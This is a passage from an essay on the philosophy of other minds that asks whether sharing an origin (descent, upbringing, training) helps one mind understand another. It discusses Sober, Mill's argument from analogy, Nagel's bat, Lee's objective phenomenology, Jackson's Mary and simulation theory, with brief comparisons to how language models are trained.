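# Does a shared origin help one mind understand another?

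## What counts as a shared origin, and what counts as understanding

Understanding another mind means finding out, from the outside, what a creature or system thinks, feels or is about to do. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question about how people can know other people's minds. Psychologists and students of animal behaviour have turned parts of it into experiments, and in the last few years researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI systems. All of this work raises the question of whether an observer who resembles another mind, because the two evolved, grew up or trained in the same way, understands it better than a stranger would. Doctors successfully treat diseases they have never had, and zoologists have worked out a great deal about bats, but people mostly assume that a shared origin helps, as when one soldier tries to understand another.

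Suppose a man witnesses three events. A woman pinned under a bookcase shouts for help, a chimpanzee with its hand in a wire snare screams towards its group, and a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, prints the words "please help me". It seems obvious that being human helps him understand the woman, since he has shouted like that himself and remembers why. With the chimpanzee, some people would trust his feeling of recognition, while others would call it sentimental. With the language model, many would say that feeling misleads him.

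Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, distinguishes two inferences that such a witness might draw. In a behaviour-to-mind inference, the witness concludes from the cry alone that the one who cries is in distress. In a self-to-other inference, he also uses his own case: he is usually in distress when he cries out like that, so the other probably is too. Sober thinks the interesting problem is how much this extra evidence is worth. For example, if the cry alone makes distress 60 percent likely, should the witness's own case change that probability, and by how much?

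Sober's answer depends on who is crying. He thinks the witness's own case is evidence about other people and, usually more weakly, about animals that inherited the behaviour from an ancestor they share with us. He speculates that it is no evidence about an extraterrestrial whose ancestors evolved separately, and arguably none about a computer, which engineers have built to produce the behaviour. His examples are computers that play chess or pass Turing tests (tests of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation). A language model fits the description less neatly, because it learned to write from text by human beings, some of whom really were in trouble when they asked for help. Human distress is therefore among the causes of the model's own sentence asking for help, which explains why the sentence sounds right but doesn't show that anything like distress in the model produced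 it on this occasion.

### Origin and likeness

A shared origin is a common causal history that shaped two minds. Descent is the obvious kind, but upbringing and culture also count. As Sober points out, children are more likely to speak Korean if their parents do, though there is no gene for Korean, and students of one teacher can come to resemble each other without being related. A common environment can also make people alike without any learning. If flu is spreading through a town, one resident's fever is some evidence that a neighbour has one too.

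Artificial systems have training instead. A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers at random, then feed the network a huge amount of text and have it predict each next word or word fragment from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Further training on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results then turns the text predictor into an assistant. When someone uses the finished model, the adjustable numbers stay fixed. The model converts the user's text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ with every input. Anyone with a copy of the model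 can record all of them, or alter some partway through and see how the output changes, which neuroscientists can't do as completely with a living brain.

Language models can share an origin to different degrees. Developers often train several copies of one trained network further, each for a different purpose, and those copies have most of their history in common. Models from rival companies may share a large part of their training text but no other history.

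Shared origin and likeness can each occur without the other. Biologists call likeness that two creatures inherited from a common ancestor homology, and likeness that arose separately convergence. Octopuses and people both see with a lens that focuses an image onto a retina, but their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had no such eye, so this real likeness evolved separately in each lineage. Sometimes convergence is little more than a shared word. Sober mentions the ants that biologists call slave-making. Their behaviour and human slavery have separate histories, and the shared name is no reason to think they have similar causes.

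Conversely, minds with a shared origin can become different. If one identical twin goes blind in infancy, the twins still share as much descent as two people can, and most of their upbringing, but the sighted twin has a whole range of visual experiences that the other lacks. Similarly, if developers train one copy of a language model to give its honest opinion and another to flatter, the copies' shared past may be a poor guide to what either will say.

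Two minds are similar in kind if they have similar faculties, mechanisms or experience, whatever produced the similarity. An insider is an observer who is similar in kind to the mind they are trying to understand, and an outsider is one who is not. The blind twin is an outsider to her sister's visual experience, while an extraterrestrial that had evolved something just like human pain would be an insider to ours. Similarity in kind and insider status are relative to a feature, as is shared origin. A person and an octopus share an origin for their nerve cells but not for their eyes, so there is no single answer to whether they are the same kind of mind.

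The biologist Michael Levin, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, goes further and argues that "Where did you come from?" no longer works as a guide to how people should relate to other minds. His argument covers cyborgs, hybrids of living tissue and machinery, and engineered organisms as well as AI, and he thinks only experiments can settle what sort of mind, if any, each has. He criticizes the habit of sorting beings into natural and engineered and inferring their moral standing from that. The habit does look weak, but we might still learn a good deal about how a mind works from where it came from, even if its origin can't settle whether to take it seriously.

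### Having a history and knowing about it

Sharing an origin also differs from knowing about one. An extraterrestrial biologist with no relatives on Earth could learn from fossils and genomes that humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor some millions of years ago. If she established that humans scream in a snare because they are in pain, she could take this as evidence about chimpanzees, even if she had never felt pain herself. Sober allows that the problem of extending a finding from one creature to another doesn't have to begin with introspection. A human infant, by contrast, shares the evolutionary history but knows nothing about it. Even so, Sober observes that a person's own mental state can indicate what others feel, whether or not that person knows that it does or understands why.

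A shared origin might help one mind understand another because it provides information. In that case, an outsider can look the information up, and the insider's advantage disappears. But a shared origin might instead help because it leaves both minds with the same equipment, which one can use to understand the other. Reading about the origin may then be no substitute for sharing it.

### Four kinds of understanding

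"Understanding a mind" covers at least four achievements, and one example can illustrate all of them. A man in an office suffers from migraines.

- A colleague has noticed that on days when he lowers the blinds he goes home within the hour. She can predict his behaviour. She may have no idea why he does it, or may have the wrong idea.
- A friend sees the lowered blinds and realises that his head hurts and the light is making it worse. The friend has identified the mental state behind the behaviour. Psychologists measure this sort of success as empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's judgement of someone's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own report.
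- A neurologist can say what happens in the nervous system during an attack and why a certain drug stops it. This is an explanation of the mechanism. The corresponding work on neural networks goes by the name of interpretability: research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings.
- Another migraine sufferer knows what it is like. Philosophers call this phenomenal knowledge, meaning knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it.

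None of these kinds of understanding guarantees the others. The neurologist may never have had a headache. The fellow sufferer may be bad at predicting when the man will go home, and may be wrong about what causes the attacks. The friend can be right that he is in pain but wrong about what he'll do, because some people in pain leave and others stay. Even a complete record of a mechanism may not provide the other kinds of understanding. For example, a researcher who has every activation from a language model still has to work out what beliefs or aims, if any, those numbers correspond to.

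People also want to know why someone thinks or feels as they do, and what it means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* credits the philosopher Dan Zahavi with separating this "why" question from the question of what others think and feel. The "why" question probably doesn't need its own category. The answer is often another mental state (someone is short with everyone because he is afraid of the next attack) and sometimes a mechanism, and people who complain that nobody understands what their illness means to them may be asking for phenomenal knowledge.

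An observer can reach these kinds of understanding by different means. One is mental simulation, which is predicting another mind by feeding its supposed situation into one's own mental processes. The friend imagines sitting under bright office lights with a splitting headache, notices that he wants to leave, and expects the man to leave. The alternative is theory-based mindreading, in which the friend relies on general beliefs about how minds work, such as that people in pain avoid whatever makes it worse, without using his own mind as a model. "Simulation" also has an unrelated meaning in philosophy and computer science, where a simulated mind is one that exists inside a computed world, like a game character who really thinks. Such a mind might or might not be good at mental simulation.

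### The problem of other minds

Philosophers usually start from a more radical doubt. A person usually knows directly that she is in pain or that she believes today is Tuesday, but she never knows such things directly about anyone else. She has privileged access to her own mind, meaning that she has information an outside observer with the same evidence would not have. Telepathy wouldn't give her the same access to another mind. A. J. Ayer remarked, in a line the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that "telepathy is no better than the telephone", because if she came to feel someone else's pain, it would then be her own.

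The encyclopedia's entry also distinguishes a thin problem, the everyday risk of misjudging what somebody feels, from a thick one, the possibility that everyone else is an automaton with no inner life. Philosophers of the last century focused mostly on the thick problem and gave little thought to whether solving it would help with the thin one. The question of whether insiders or outsiders read other minds better is closer to the thin problem, since it mostly presupposes that those minds exist. But the classic answer to the thick problem is an inference from one's own mind to the minds of others, so it is the natural place to see what an observer's own case can contribute.

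That answer is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill put forward in 1865. He gave two reasons for believing that other people had feelings. They had bodies like his, and he knew from his own case that such a body was the condition for having feelings. They also showed outward signs that he knew were caused by feelings in his own case. He could observe the bodies and the outward signs, and he inferred the feelings that came between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) gives the textbook example: when I burn myself, it hurts and I cry out and wince; other people also cry out and wince when they burn themselves, so they are in pain too.

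Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, reduced the inference to a general postulate. Suppose that whenever events of classes A and B are both observable, there is reason to believe that A causes B. Then if someone observes A when B is unobservable, B probably occurs, and if someone observes B when A is unobservable, A probably occurred. If A is pain and B is crying out, the second half of the postulate lets an observer infer that a stranger who cries out is probably in pain.

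Inferring a cause from its effect is risky because different causes can have the same effect, as seems to be the case with the language model's plea for help. The philosopher Alec Hyslop therefore prefers to argue from cause to effect. His own brain states cause his mental states, and like causes have like effects, so similar brain states in other people will cause similar mental states. This argument is safer, but it depends entirely on physical similarity. It works well for the woman under the bookcase, less well for the chimpanzee, and poorly for any computer.

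The best-known objection is that the argument generalises from a sample of one. Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations, Sec. 293*, asks, "how can I generalize the one case so irresponsibly?" Duncan Pritchard adds that the one case is apparently unrepresentative. Ayer replied that a person has observed thousands of links between feeling and behaviour. Hyslop and Frank Jackson, who defend the argument themselves, thought this reply fails because all those links come from one body. The links support the conclusion that a lot of behaviour goes along with mental states, but that could be true even if some bodies had no mental states. Their own defence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that one case is enough when it suffices to establish a causal link. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, similarly argues that analogies can be well suited to drawing conclusions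 from a single instance, though he grants that other difficulties remain. Sober thinks what matters is whether a common cause connects the two minds, not the size of the sample.

Wittgenstein also raised a deeper objection. Suppose everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes could hold different things, or some could be empty, and people could still use the word in the same way. So the word can't name whatever is in the box. If "pain" worked that way, the private feel of one's own pain would be no part of the word's meaning, and the step from "I have this" to "she has this" would have no clear content. This threatens phenomenal knowledge of others much more than it threatens prediction, which doesn't require access to their private experience.

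Many philosophers now prefer to explain how we know other minds without starting from their own case. Robert Pargetter defends the view that we infer other people's minds as we infer electrons. We observe neither, but they best explain what we do observe. Because this reasoning doesn't start from the observer's own feelings, it can apply to creatures who behave and feel quite unlike the observer. Andrew Melnyk objects that although behaviour can support the hypothesis that some inner state makes people pull their hands from a fire, the observer could only have learned from personal experience that the state hurts and what hurting is. If Melnyk is right, an outsider can learn a lot about other minds but will still miss part of what an insider knows.

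There are four main positions on how much a shared origin matters. One is that likeness is required, because nobody can know what an experience is like without having had something similar. Another is that likeness is convenient, because one mind can serve as a working model of another like it, so its owner doesn't need a theory. Others hold that common descent is evidence, strong or weak, about what goes on in a relative. And some philosophers and scientists think that an outsider with enough behaviour to interpret, or a good enough view of the mechanism, can understand a mind as well as any insider. These positions are partly compatible, so someone could consistently believe that likeness is necessary for knowing what an experience is like, helpful for guessing what a friend feels, and useless for explaining a mechanism.

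## The view that only a similar mind can know what an experience is like

The best-known argument that understanding another mind can require being like it is in Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Most bats navigate and find food by echolocation, emitting rapid, high-pitched calls and detecting the echoes from nearby objects. Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences, but their main sense works unlike any of ours. He mainly wanted to know whether a physical theory could explain consciousness. His claim about when one mind can understand another was a step towards answering that question, and he made it more cautiously than its reputation suggests.

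### Nagel's argument

On Nagel's definition, an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. The phrase "something it is like" refers to how things are for the organism, not to what they resemble in our own experience. The argument has four premises.

1. Facts about what an experience is like belong to a point of view. If we took away the bat's viewpoint, nothing would remain of what it was like to be a bat.
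2. A point of view is a type, which many individuals can share. Experience is therefore not locked inside its owner, and one person can know and say what another's experience is like.
3. To understand such a statement from the inside, an observer must be able to take up the point of view in question, and only someone sufficiently similar can do that.
4. The more the other creature differs from the observer, the less success the observer can expect.

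Bats are too different from us for us to imagine their experience well. A person who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day learns only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. Adding things to human experience or subtracting them doesn't help, because we are still working from human experience. We can say that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats probably feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. Nagel calls this a schematic conception. He thinks each of these experiences also has a specific character that we can't conceive.

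Nagel rejects the idea that a fact nobody can conceive is no fact at all. Intelligent bats or Martians, he argues, might be unable to form any idea of what it is like to be human. If they concluded that there was nothing specific to know, we would know they were wrong.

In a footnote he adds that even forming a conception of what it is like to be a bat requires taking up the bat's point of view. He is not claiming that we cannot know what it is like, and someone who can take up that point of view roughly or partially will get a rough or partial conception. Even our understanding of other people is only partial. In *Bat Science*, McGinn says more bluntly that the psychology of bats is stuck, because we don't have the sensations that bats have when they echolocate and so have no adequate conception of them.

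Origin does not appear in any of the four premises. For Nagel, the observer has to be similar enough to the subject, however that similarity came about. He says, for instance, that the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth is inaccessible to him, although they share the same evolutionary history. Descent matters elsewhere in the paper, since part of his reason for believing that bats have experiences is that they are mammals. But being more closely related to bats than to wasps or flounders doesn't tell us what sonar is like. A shared origin matters to this argument only because it is the usual cause of similarity.

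### The older argument about human affairs

Long before Nagel, philosophers of history had argued that people know human things from the inside. Giambattista Vico, who taught rhetoric in Naples, held that one can fully know only what one has made, so only God fully understands nature. He argued in his *New Science* (1725, with a final edition in 1744) that people can understand laws, languages and states because people made them. To explain how we can understand institutions we didn't help to make, such as those of ancient Rome, Vico appealed to the similarity of human minds. Human minds made the institutions, so we can find the principles behind them within our own minds. But he wrote that we cannot imagine at all how the first, savage human beings thought, and can comprehend it only with great effort, which comes close to separating phenomenal knowledge from other kinds.

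Wilhelm Dilthey, a German philosopher who died in 1911, used a similar idea to explain how history and the other human sciences differ from physics. He said that we explain nature but understand mental life. A historian treats a letter or a law as an expression of something a person lived through, and draws on her own experience to reconstruct it. Dilthey thought this works because people share a common human nature and differ more in the strength of their traits than in which traits they have. He admitted, for example, that a modern person has little chance of going through anything like Martin Luther's religious struggles, but he thought that someone who read the letters and records of the period could relive part of Luther's experience.

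Vico and Dilthey were explaining how human beings understand one another, while Nagel was explaining why they can't understand other kinds of creature in the same way. Vico and Dilthey wanted to understand actions, texts and institutions. Nagel's argument is about how an experience feels, even if it is only an itch that has no significance for anyone.

Dilthey's view implies that a Martian without our nature would not just miss how Luther's fear of damnation felt, but also struggle to explain his actions. The second claim seems too strong. A Martian who knew that Luther believed in hell, and that humans go to great lengths to avoid what they fear, would have a large part of the explanation. Dilthey later put more weight on shared history, because he thought people understand one another through a common language and customs, but an outsider can study those.

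### Does the science of bats get any further?

The zoologist Donald Griffin, who discovered bat echolocation with Robert Galambos, thought Nagel's attitude discouraged research. Salzani (2022), in *Looking at Bats*, recounts that Griffin called it "paralytic perfectionism", arguing that nobody has perfect data and that an incomplete understanding is still worth having. His criticism is a little unfair to Nagel, who allows for partial understanding, but it leaves open how much of a bat's point of view scientists could recover.

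In a 1993 chapter, *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, the philosopher Kathleen Akins tried to find out what a bat's experience is like. She searched the research on hunting bats for two kinds of clue. If an animal's nervous system doesn't respond to something, that thing probably plays no part in its experience. And if the animal can tell red from green, its experiences of the two probably differ. Richard Dawkins had proposed that bats use echoes to do something like seeing. They need an internal model of where objects are in space, just as we do, and in his view it doesn't matter whether the data come from light or sound.

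Akins thought the evidence pointed the other way. As Salzani describes her case, a bat's sonar reaches only about three metres, and a hunting bat repeats the same sequence of search, approach and catch. She asked readers to picture a pilot inside the bat's brain, steering by dials that show, for example, the target's distance and direction. A few simple rules connecting the dials to the wings could replace the pilot. She concluded that the bat probably doesn't use sonar to represent a world of objects, and that it may have no point of view.

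Allen-Hermanson disputes the biology in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues with the calls of the approach or the final stage, apparently because it remembers what it is chasing. An animal following a fixed script would start its search again from the beginning. In one experiment, bats changed their flight paths and calls when an obstacle appeared in their flight corridor, and these reactions faded with time, presumably because the bats had updated their map of the place. Bats also use their eyes. One echolocating species can detect moving stripes equivalent to objects about four millimetres wide, and field studies suggest that some bats find their way home by fences and clumps of trees. So even if sonar only steered the wings, a bat could have a visual point of view.

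These are good objections, and Akins had been tentative anyway. She wrote that she could not take a stand on whether being a bat is like anything, and that she was disappointed by how little insight she had gained into the bat's subjective state.

The dispute about the biology doesn't affect the four premises. If bats have no point of view, Nagel picked a bad example, but nothing follows about creatures that do have one. If bats do have one, we haven't yet learned from the physiology what it is like. Dawkins, Akins and Allen-Hermanson all started from research on echolocation, but Dawkins concluded that echolocating is much like seeing, Akins that it may be like nothing, and Allen-Hermanson that it is a form of hearing.

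Akins (1993), in *A bat without qualities?*, also challenges the intuition behind the argument, that scientists could describe the structure of an experience, or what it represents, and still leave out its tone or shading. She doubts that anyone can separate the two. In the thought experiment that Allen-Hermanson discusses, we try to imagine the look of a messy office while removing everything it represents, including the papers, their shapes and their colours. We have no idea how to do this. Allen-Hermanson grants the point, but replies that even if the feel of an experience always comes with content, we may still be unable to derive the feel from the content. This seems right. Someone with a perfect floor plan of the office and a list of the wavelengths each object reflects might still not know how it looks to a person standing in the doorway.

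### How much structure an outsider can grasp

At the end of his paper, Nagel called for an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who can't have them, without relying on empathy or imagination. He suggested starting with concepts for explaining sight to someone blind from birth. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would be of little use, but that structural features of perception might be easier to convey. He expected any such effort to reach a limit eventually. Marchesini (2025), in *Feeling Like a Bat*, reads Nagel as leaving us only two options, describing the bat's behaviour from outside or projecting human experience onto it, but Nagel's proposal is neither of these.

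Andrew Lee, in *Objective Phenomenology* (2022), works out what such a project could achieve. He defines a point of view as a set of experiential capacities, meaning the kinds of experience a creature can have. A fact is objective if creatures with any point of view could understand it, and subjective if only creatures with particular points of view could. Differences in intelligence don't count, so algebra isn't subjective just because dogs can't follow it.

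Lee then asks how anyone acquires the concept of a particular experience. People can introspect an experience while having it and abstract a general concept from it. They can also extrapolate, as in Hume's example of a person who has seen every shade of blue except one and can perhaps imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. Or they can recombine experiences, as when someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet, but never together, imagines both at once. All these methods start from experiences the person has had. If a bat's experiences vary in some way that ours never do, even a perfect imagination could not construct that variation from our own experiences. This is a better reason to accept Nagel's claim about similarity than the failure of any single attempt to imagine being a bat. It also suggests that understanding should fade gradually as creatures become less alike, because the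 fewer elements of experience they share, the less of each other's experience they can imagine.

Lee argues that this limit does not apply to the structure of experience. A structural fact about experiences describes how they relate to one another without mentioning any particular quality. Human colour experiences, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so we can represent each one as a point in a three-dimensional space, with similar-looking colours close together. If we delete the names of the colours, only the geometry and the information that the points stand for experiences remain, and somebody who had never seen a colour could understand both.

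Lee imagines an alien species with two kinds of experience that we lack. Suppose we learn that one kind has exactly the geometry of human colour experience, and that the other needs an unbounded, symmetrical space of seven dimensions. We would still have no idea of the qualities involved, but we would have ruled out a great many possibilities about what it is like to be the alien.

An outsider might also be able to describe how much detail an experience leaves open. A word at the edge of your vision, for example, looks like text without looking like any particular word. In *Low Res Consciousness*, Yetter Chappell argues that the right sort of being could have experiences that are radically sparse in this way. We can understand that suggestion without knowing what the being's senses feel like.

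The geometry of a bat's experience may not be what people wanted to know about. Lee answers that structure is part of what an experience is like, because a complete description of the experience would include how its qualities are arranged as well as which qualities they are. That seems fair, but his result is limited in two ways. Understanding a structural fact about experiences requires the concept of experience, which Lee thinks any creature with experiences has the capacity to acquire, and he sets aside beings that have no experiences. So this kind of understanding still requires some likeness between minds, though very little.

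Understanding a claim is much easier than finding out whether it is true. Suppose that scientists know every physical fact about some creature and that it is conscious. Its experiences might vary along one dimension or along ten. Lee thinks that nothing the scientists know would entail either hypothesis, although some evidence might favour one.

### A missing fact or a missing ability

Bats differ from us in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference keeps us from knowing what their experience is like. Frank Jackson, the defender of the argument from analogy, described a much cleaner case in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in the eye and brain when people look at ripe tomatoes.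 Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what seeing red is like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up this conclusion.

Like the people she studies, Mary has human ancestors, human eyes and, we are to suppose, a working visual system, but she still doesn't know what red looks like to them. Being the same kind of creature is therefore not enough to know what an experience is like. It makes a person able to have the experience, but to know what it is like she must also have it, or have other experiences similar enough to build on. In Lee's terms, Mary shares the point of view of people who see colours but hasn't yet used it.

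In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. He argued that knowing what an experience is like consists of the abilities to remember it, imagine it and recognise it when it comes again. Lectures don't give anyone these abilities, just as they don't teach anyone to ride a bicycle. Lewis didn't think the experience was strictly necessary, since sufficiently precise neurosurgery might make the same change in Mary's brain. If he is right, we don't know what it is like to be a bat because we lack these abilities, not because any truth about bats is beyond our reach.

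Michael Tye and others have objected that a person can know what an experience is like without having the abilities that Lewis listed. They argue from experiences of fine detail. Someone looking at one red square on a paint chart seems to know exactly what it looks like, but a minute later she may be unable to pick it out from its neighbours or imagine it accurately.

Another possibility is that Mary acquires a new concept. Allen-Hermanson uses this idea to reply to Patricia Churchland, who pointed out that nobody expects a complete understanding of pregnancy to make them pregnant, so a complete neuroscience of smelling mint shouldn't have to produce the smell. Allen-Hermanson answers that people who aren't pregnant can grasp every concept needed to understand pregnancy, whereas the concept of a minty smell may be available only to those who can at least imagine it. If so, Churchland is right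 that the theory needn't produce the smell, but a reader who can't imagine it will still lack a concept needed to understand it fully.

On all of these accounts, people normally get what Mary lacks from experience and can't get it from books. The accounts disagree about whether lacking it makes her ignorant of something about other people. It does if what she lacks is a fact, but not if Lewis is right, in which case she needn't hold any false beliefs about them or leave any question about them unanswered.

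### What a sighted person can say about echolocation

Suppose a sighted zoologist who has never used sonar writes down what she knows about a bat's. Some of it is ordinary biology, such as the fact that the bat changes its calls as it closes in on an insect. She can also describe the region the calls cover. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Bat Signals*, a researcher there named Ratcliffe records approaching bats with a wooden cross fitted with tiny microphones and reconstructs the shape and breadth of each animal's beam of sound. Other statements she might make are more contentious. The table applies each view to three examples.

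| Statement | Nagel | Lee | Lewis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bat's beam of sound has a certain shape. | She can understand it. | She can understand it. | She can understand it. |
| The bat's echo experiences vary along a certain number of dimensions. | She may be able to understand it, though it leaves something out. | She can understand it fully, but may be unable to establish it. | She can understand it, as she can any other fact. |
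| The echo of a moth feels like *this* to the bat. | She can understand it only as far as she can take up the bat's point of view. | She can't understand it if the quality is too unlike any she could experience. | There is no extra fact here. She lacks the ability to imagine the experience. |

How far the last statement is beyond the zoologist's understanding depends partly on how alien sonar is to people. Nagel mentions that blind people can detect nearby objects with vocal clicks or taps of a cane, and he wonders whether someone who knew what that was like could extend it in imagination to a bat's much finer sonar. Allen-Hermanson is more confident. He points out that expert human echolocators have auditory experiences, though odd ones, and suggests that we may be able to know what a bat's sonar is like. If he is right, bats are more similar to people than the zoologist thought, but understanding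 their experience could still require a similar mind.

Suppose instead that the echo really is unlike anything she could experience, and that Nagel's premises are all true. Then she can't fully conceive of what the moth's echo is like for the bat, but she can still predict that the bat will turn towards the moth and explain how its brain works out the distance. Nagel himself says that human scientists face no comparable obstacle in studying the bat's nervous system, and that Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will. The only explanation he thinks we lack is how a physical process could be an experience at all. Having the experience doesn't help with that, since people who know exactly what pain is like are just as puzzled about why a state of the brain should hurt.

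## The view that we understand others by using our own minds as a model

Nagel thought that an observer must resemble a creature to know what its experience is like, but not to predict what it will do. According to simulation theory, likeness also helps with prediction, because an observer can use their own mind as a model of another. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed modern versions of this idea in 1986, and both have found earlier forms of it in the tradition of Dilthey. Part of the theory's appeal is that people can use their own minds this way even though nobody understands the human mind well enough to build one.

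### How mental simulation works

Suppose the railway cancels Priya's train while she is on her way to a job interview, and her brother wants to predict what she will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a procedure that, in his case, would go roughly like this:

1. He works out what Priya believes and wants. She believes the next train will arrive too late, and she badly wants the job.
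2. He takes on those beliefs and desires in pretence, and sets aside his own, such as his dislike of paying for taxis.
3. He lets his ordinary decision-making process run on the pretend beliefs and desires. It produces a decision to take a taxi, but because the process is "off-line", meaning disconnected from action, he doesn't call one.
4. He attributes the decision to Priya and expects her to take a taxi.

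The brother has to know something about Priya and about trains, but he doesn't need a general theory of how people make decisions.

The same method can predict what people will infer. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, give the example of Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just learned that Maria is Italian. To predict what Sven will conclude about Maria, we can pretend to believe the same two things and see what we conclude, even if we don't think all Italians like pasta. Sometimes we don't need to pretend, because we are in the same situation as the other person. If two people hear a tornado siren together, each can expect the other to run for shelter just by noticing their own urge to run (an example adapted from an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry).

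With emotions, the process may be quick and involuntary. In a brain-imaging study by Wicker and colleagues, volunteers watched videos of disgusted faces and later inhaled foul smells, and the same region, the left anterior insula, responded to both. Simulation theorists infer that seeing someone else's disgust produces a copy of it in the observer, who can then recognise the emotion. They have made similar claims about mirror neurons, cells in monkeys' brains that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. But these findings are correlations. The philosopher Pierre Jacob suggests that someone watching an action first works out the intention behind it and then uses their own motor system to predict the next movement. If so, the mirroring results from understanding the intention and can't explain how the observer understood it.

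### Gordon, Heal and Goldman

In *Simulating Minds* (2006), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that after running the simulation, the observer must look inwards before attributing the result to the other person. Priya's brother has to notice his pretend decision and classify it as a decision before he can judge that Priya will make the same one. This resembles the argument from analogy, except that he generalises from a new case he has produced in his own mind, so he doesn't have to remember earlier occasions when he missed a train.

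Gordon thinks this picture is wrong about what the brother imagines. The brother can imagine being Priya, as an actor takes on a part, rather than imagining himself in her situation. "I" then refers to her while he pretends. To find out whether she believes the next train is too late, he asks, within the pretence, whether it is too late. If the answer is yes, then that is what Priya believes. In Gordon's view, the brother usually needs neither introspection nor the concept of belief to represent her state of mind.

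Heal limits simulation to states that have content, such as beliefs and desires, and to rational connections between them. If a friend wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, we can simulate her decision to call. If she has taken an unfamiliar drug, we can't simulate its effect on her mood and have to find out what the drug does to people. Taking it ourselves might be informative, but it wouldn't be mental simulation. Heal thinks that philosophical reflection, not experiment, shows that simulation must have a substantial role in understanding people.

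These versions require different kinds of likeness. Under Heal's version, an extraterrestrial with no human relatives could simulate our decisions if it reasoned as we do. Goldman's version also covers sensations and emotions, so a similar body and nervous system matter more. Both versions, like Nagel's argument, depend on likeness, regardless of its origin.

### Why the method favours similar minds

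The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative to having a theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines happening next depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person needs a theory to imagine being a bridge because people are nothing like bridges. They argued that people are enough like each other that one person's mind can run the same sort of process as another's.

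Frank Jackson objected that anyone who simulates another mind must assume that people are alike, which is itself a small theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the similarity has to exist, but the simulator doesn't have to know about it, just as salt dissolves in water without knowing any chemistry. This seems right about how simulation works, but someone who wants to know when to trust it does need to know how alike the two minds are.

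The clearest example of the advantage comes from the psychologist Paul Harris. He imagines asking English speakers to predict which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical. They would do very well, presumably by reading each sentence and noticing whether it sounded wrong. Stich and Nichols, critics of simulation theory, accept this explanation because it is hard to believe that people store a second copy of English grammar just to predict each other's judgements. A linguist who had never learned English would need an extremely detailed description of it to do as well. But the native speaker's advantage comes from her upbringing, and it doesn't help her predict which Korean sentences will sound wrong to Korean speakers.

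Simulation can go wrong in two ways. First, the observer's decision-making process may differ from the other person's. If Priya's brother is much more cautious than she is, he will predict her decision wrongly even if he knows exactly what she believes and wants. Second, the observer may start from the wrong pretend beliefs and desires, often because he has mixed in his own knowledge or feelings. Keeping them out takes effort, so simulation theorists expect people to make egocentric errors, attributing to others what they themselves know, want or feel. People do tend to overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

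*Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and Leslie, 1995) describes an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler that can be read as a case of such leakage. The experimenters showed university students a mug with the school's logo and asked about half of them to imagine owning it and predict the lowest price they would accept. Then everyone received a mug and a real chance to sell it. In one group, the students had predicted an average price of $3.73 but then wanted $5.40. Students who hadn't made a prediction wanted even more, $6.46. People generally value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect, and the students failed to foresee this.

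These students were predicting themselves a few minutes later, so the two minds could hardly have been more alike, yet their predictions were almost a third too low. One explanation is that their indifference to a mug they didn't own affected how they imagined owning it. If so, sharing a decision-making process with someone isn't enough, and the observer must also reproduce the other's current state. Nichols, Stich and Leslie argue instead that the students didn't know about the endowment effect, and that a pretence mechanism that can't cope with owning a mug would be too unreliable to explain our everyday success at predicting people.

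### Predicting people from a theory

Philosophers call the main rival of simulation theory the theory-theory. According to this view, people understand others by drawing on mostly unspoken beliefs about how minds work, known as "folk psychology". One such belief might be that people usually do what they think will get them what they want. Some psychologists think that children build up their folk psychology as scientists build theories, by testing guesses against evidence, while others think much of it is innate. On either view, being similar to someone doesn't directly help in predicting what they will do. An insider may have had more chances to learn how people behave, but an outsider with the same beliefs about human minds would make the same predictions.

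When people predict each other correctly, it is hard to tell which method they used, but their mistakes may reveal more. If we predict people by using the same mental processes they use, we should reproduce the quirks of those processes without having to know about them. The argument from error rests on this idea and was first applied to an odd finding about lottery tickets.

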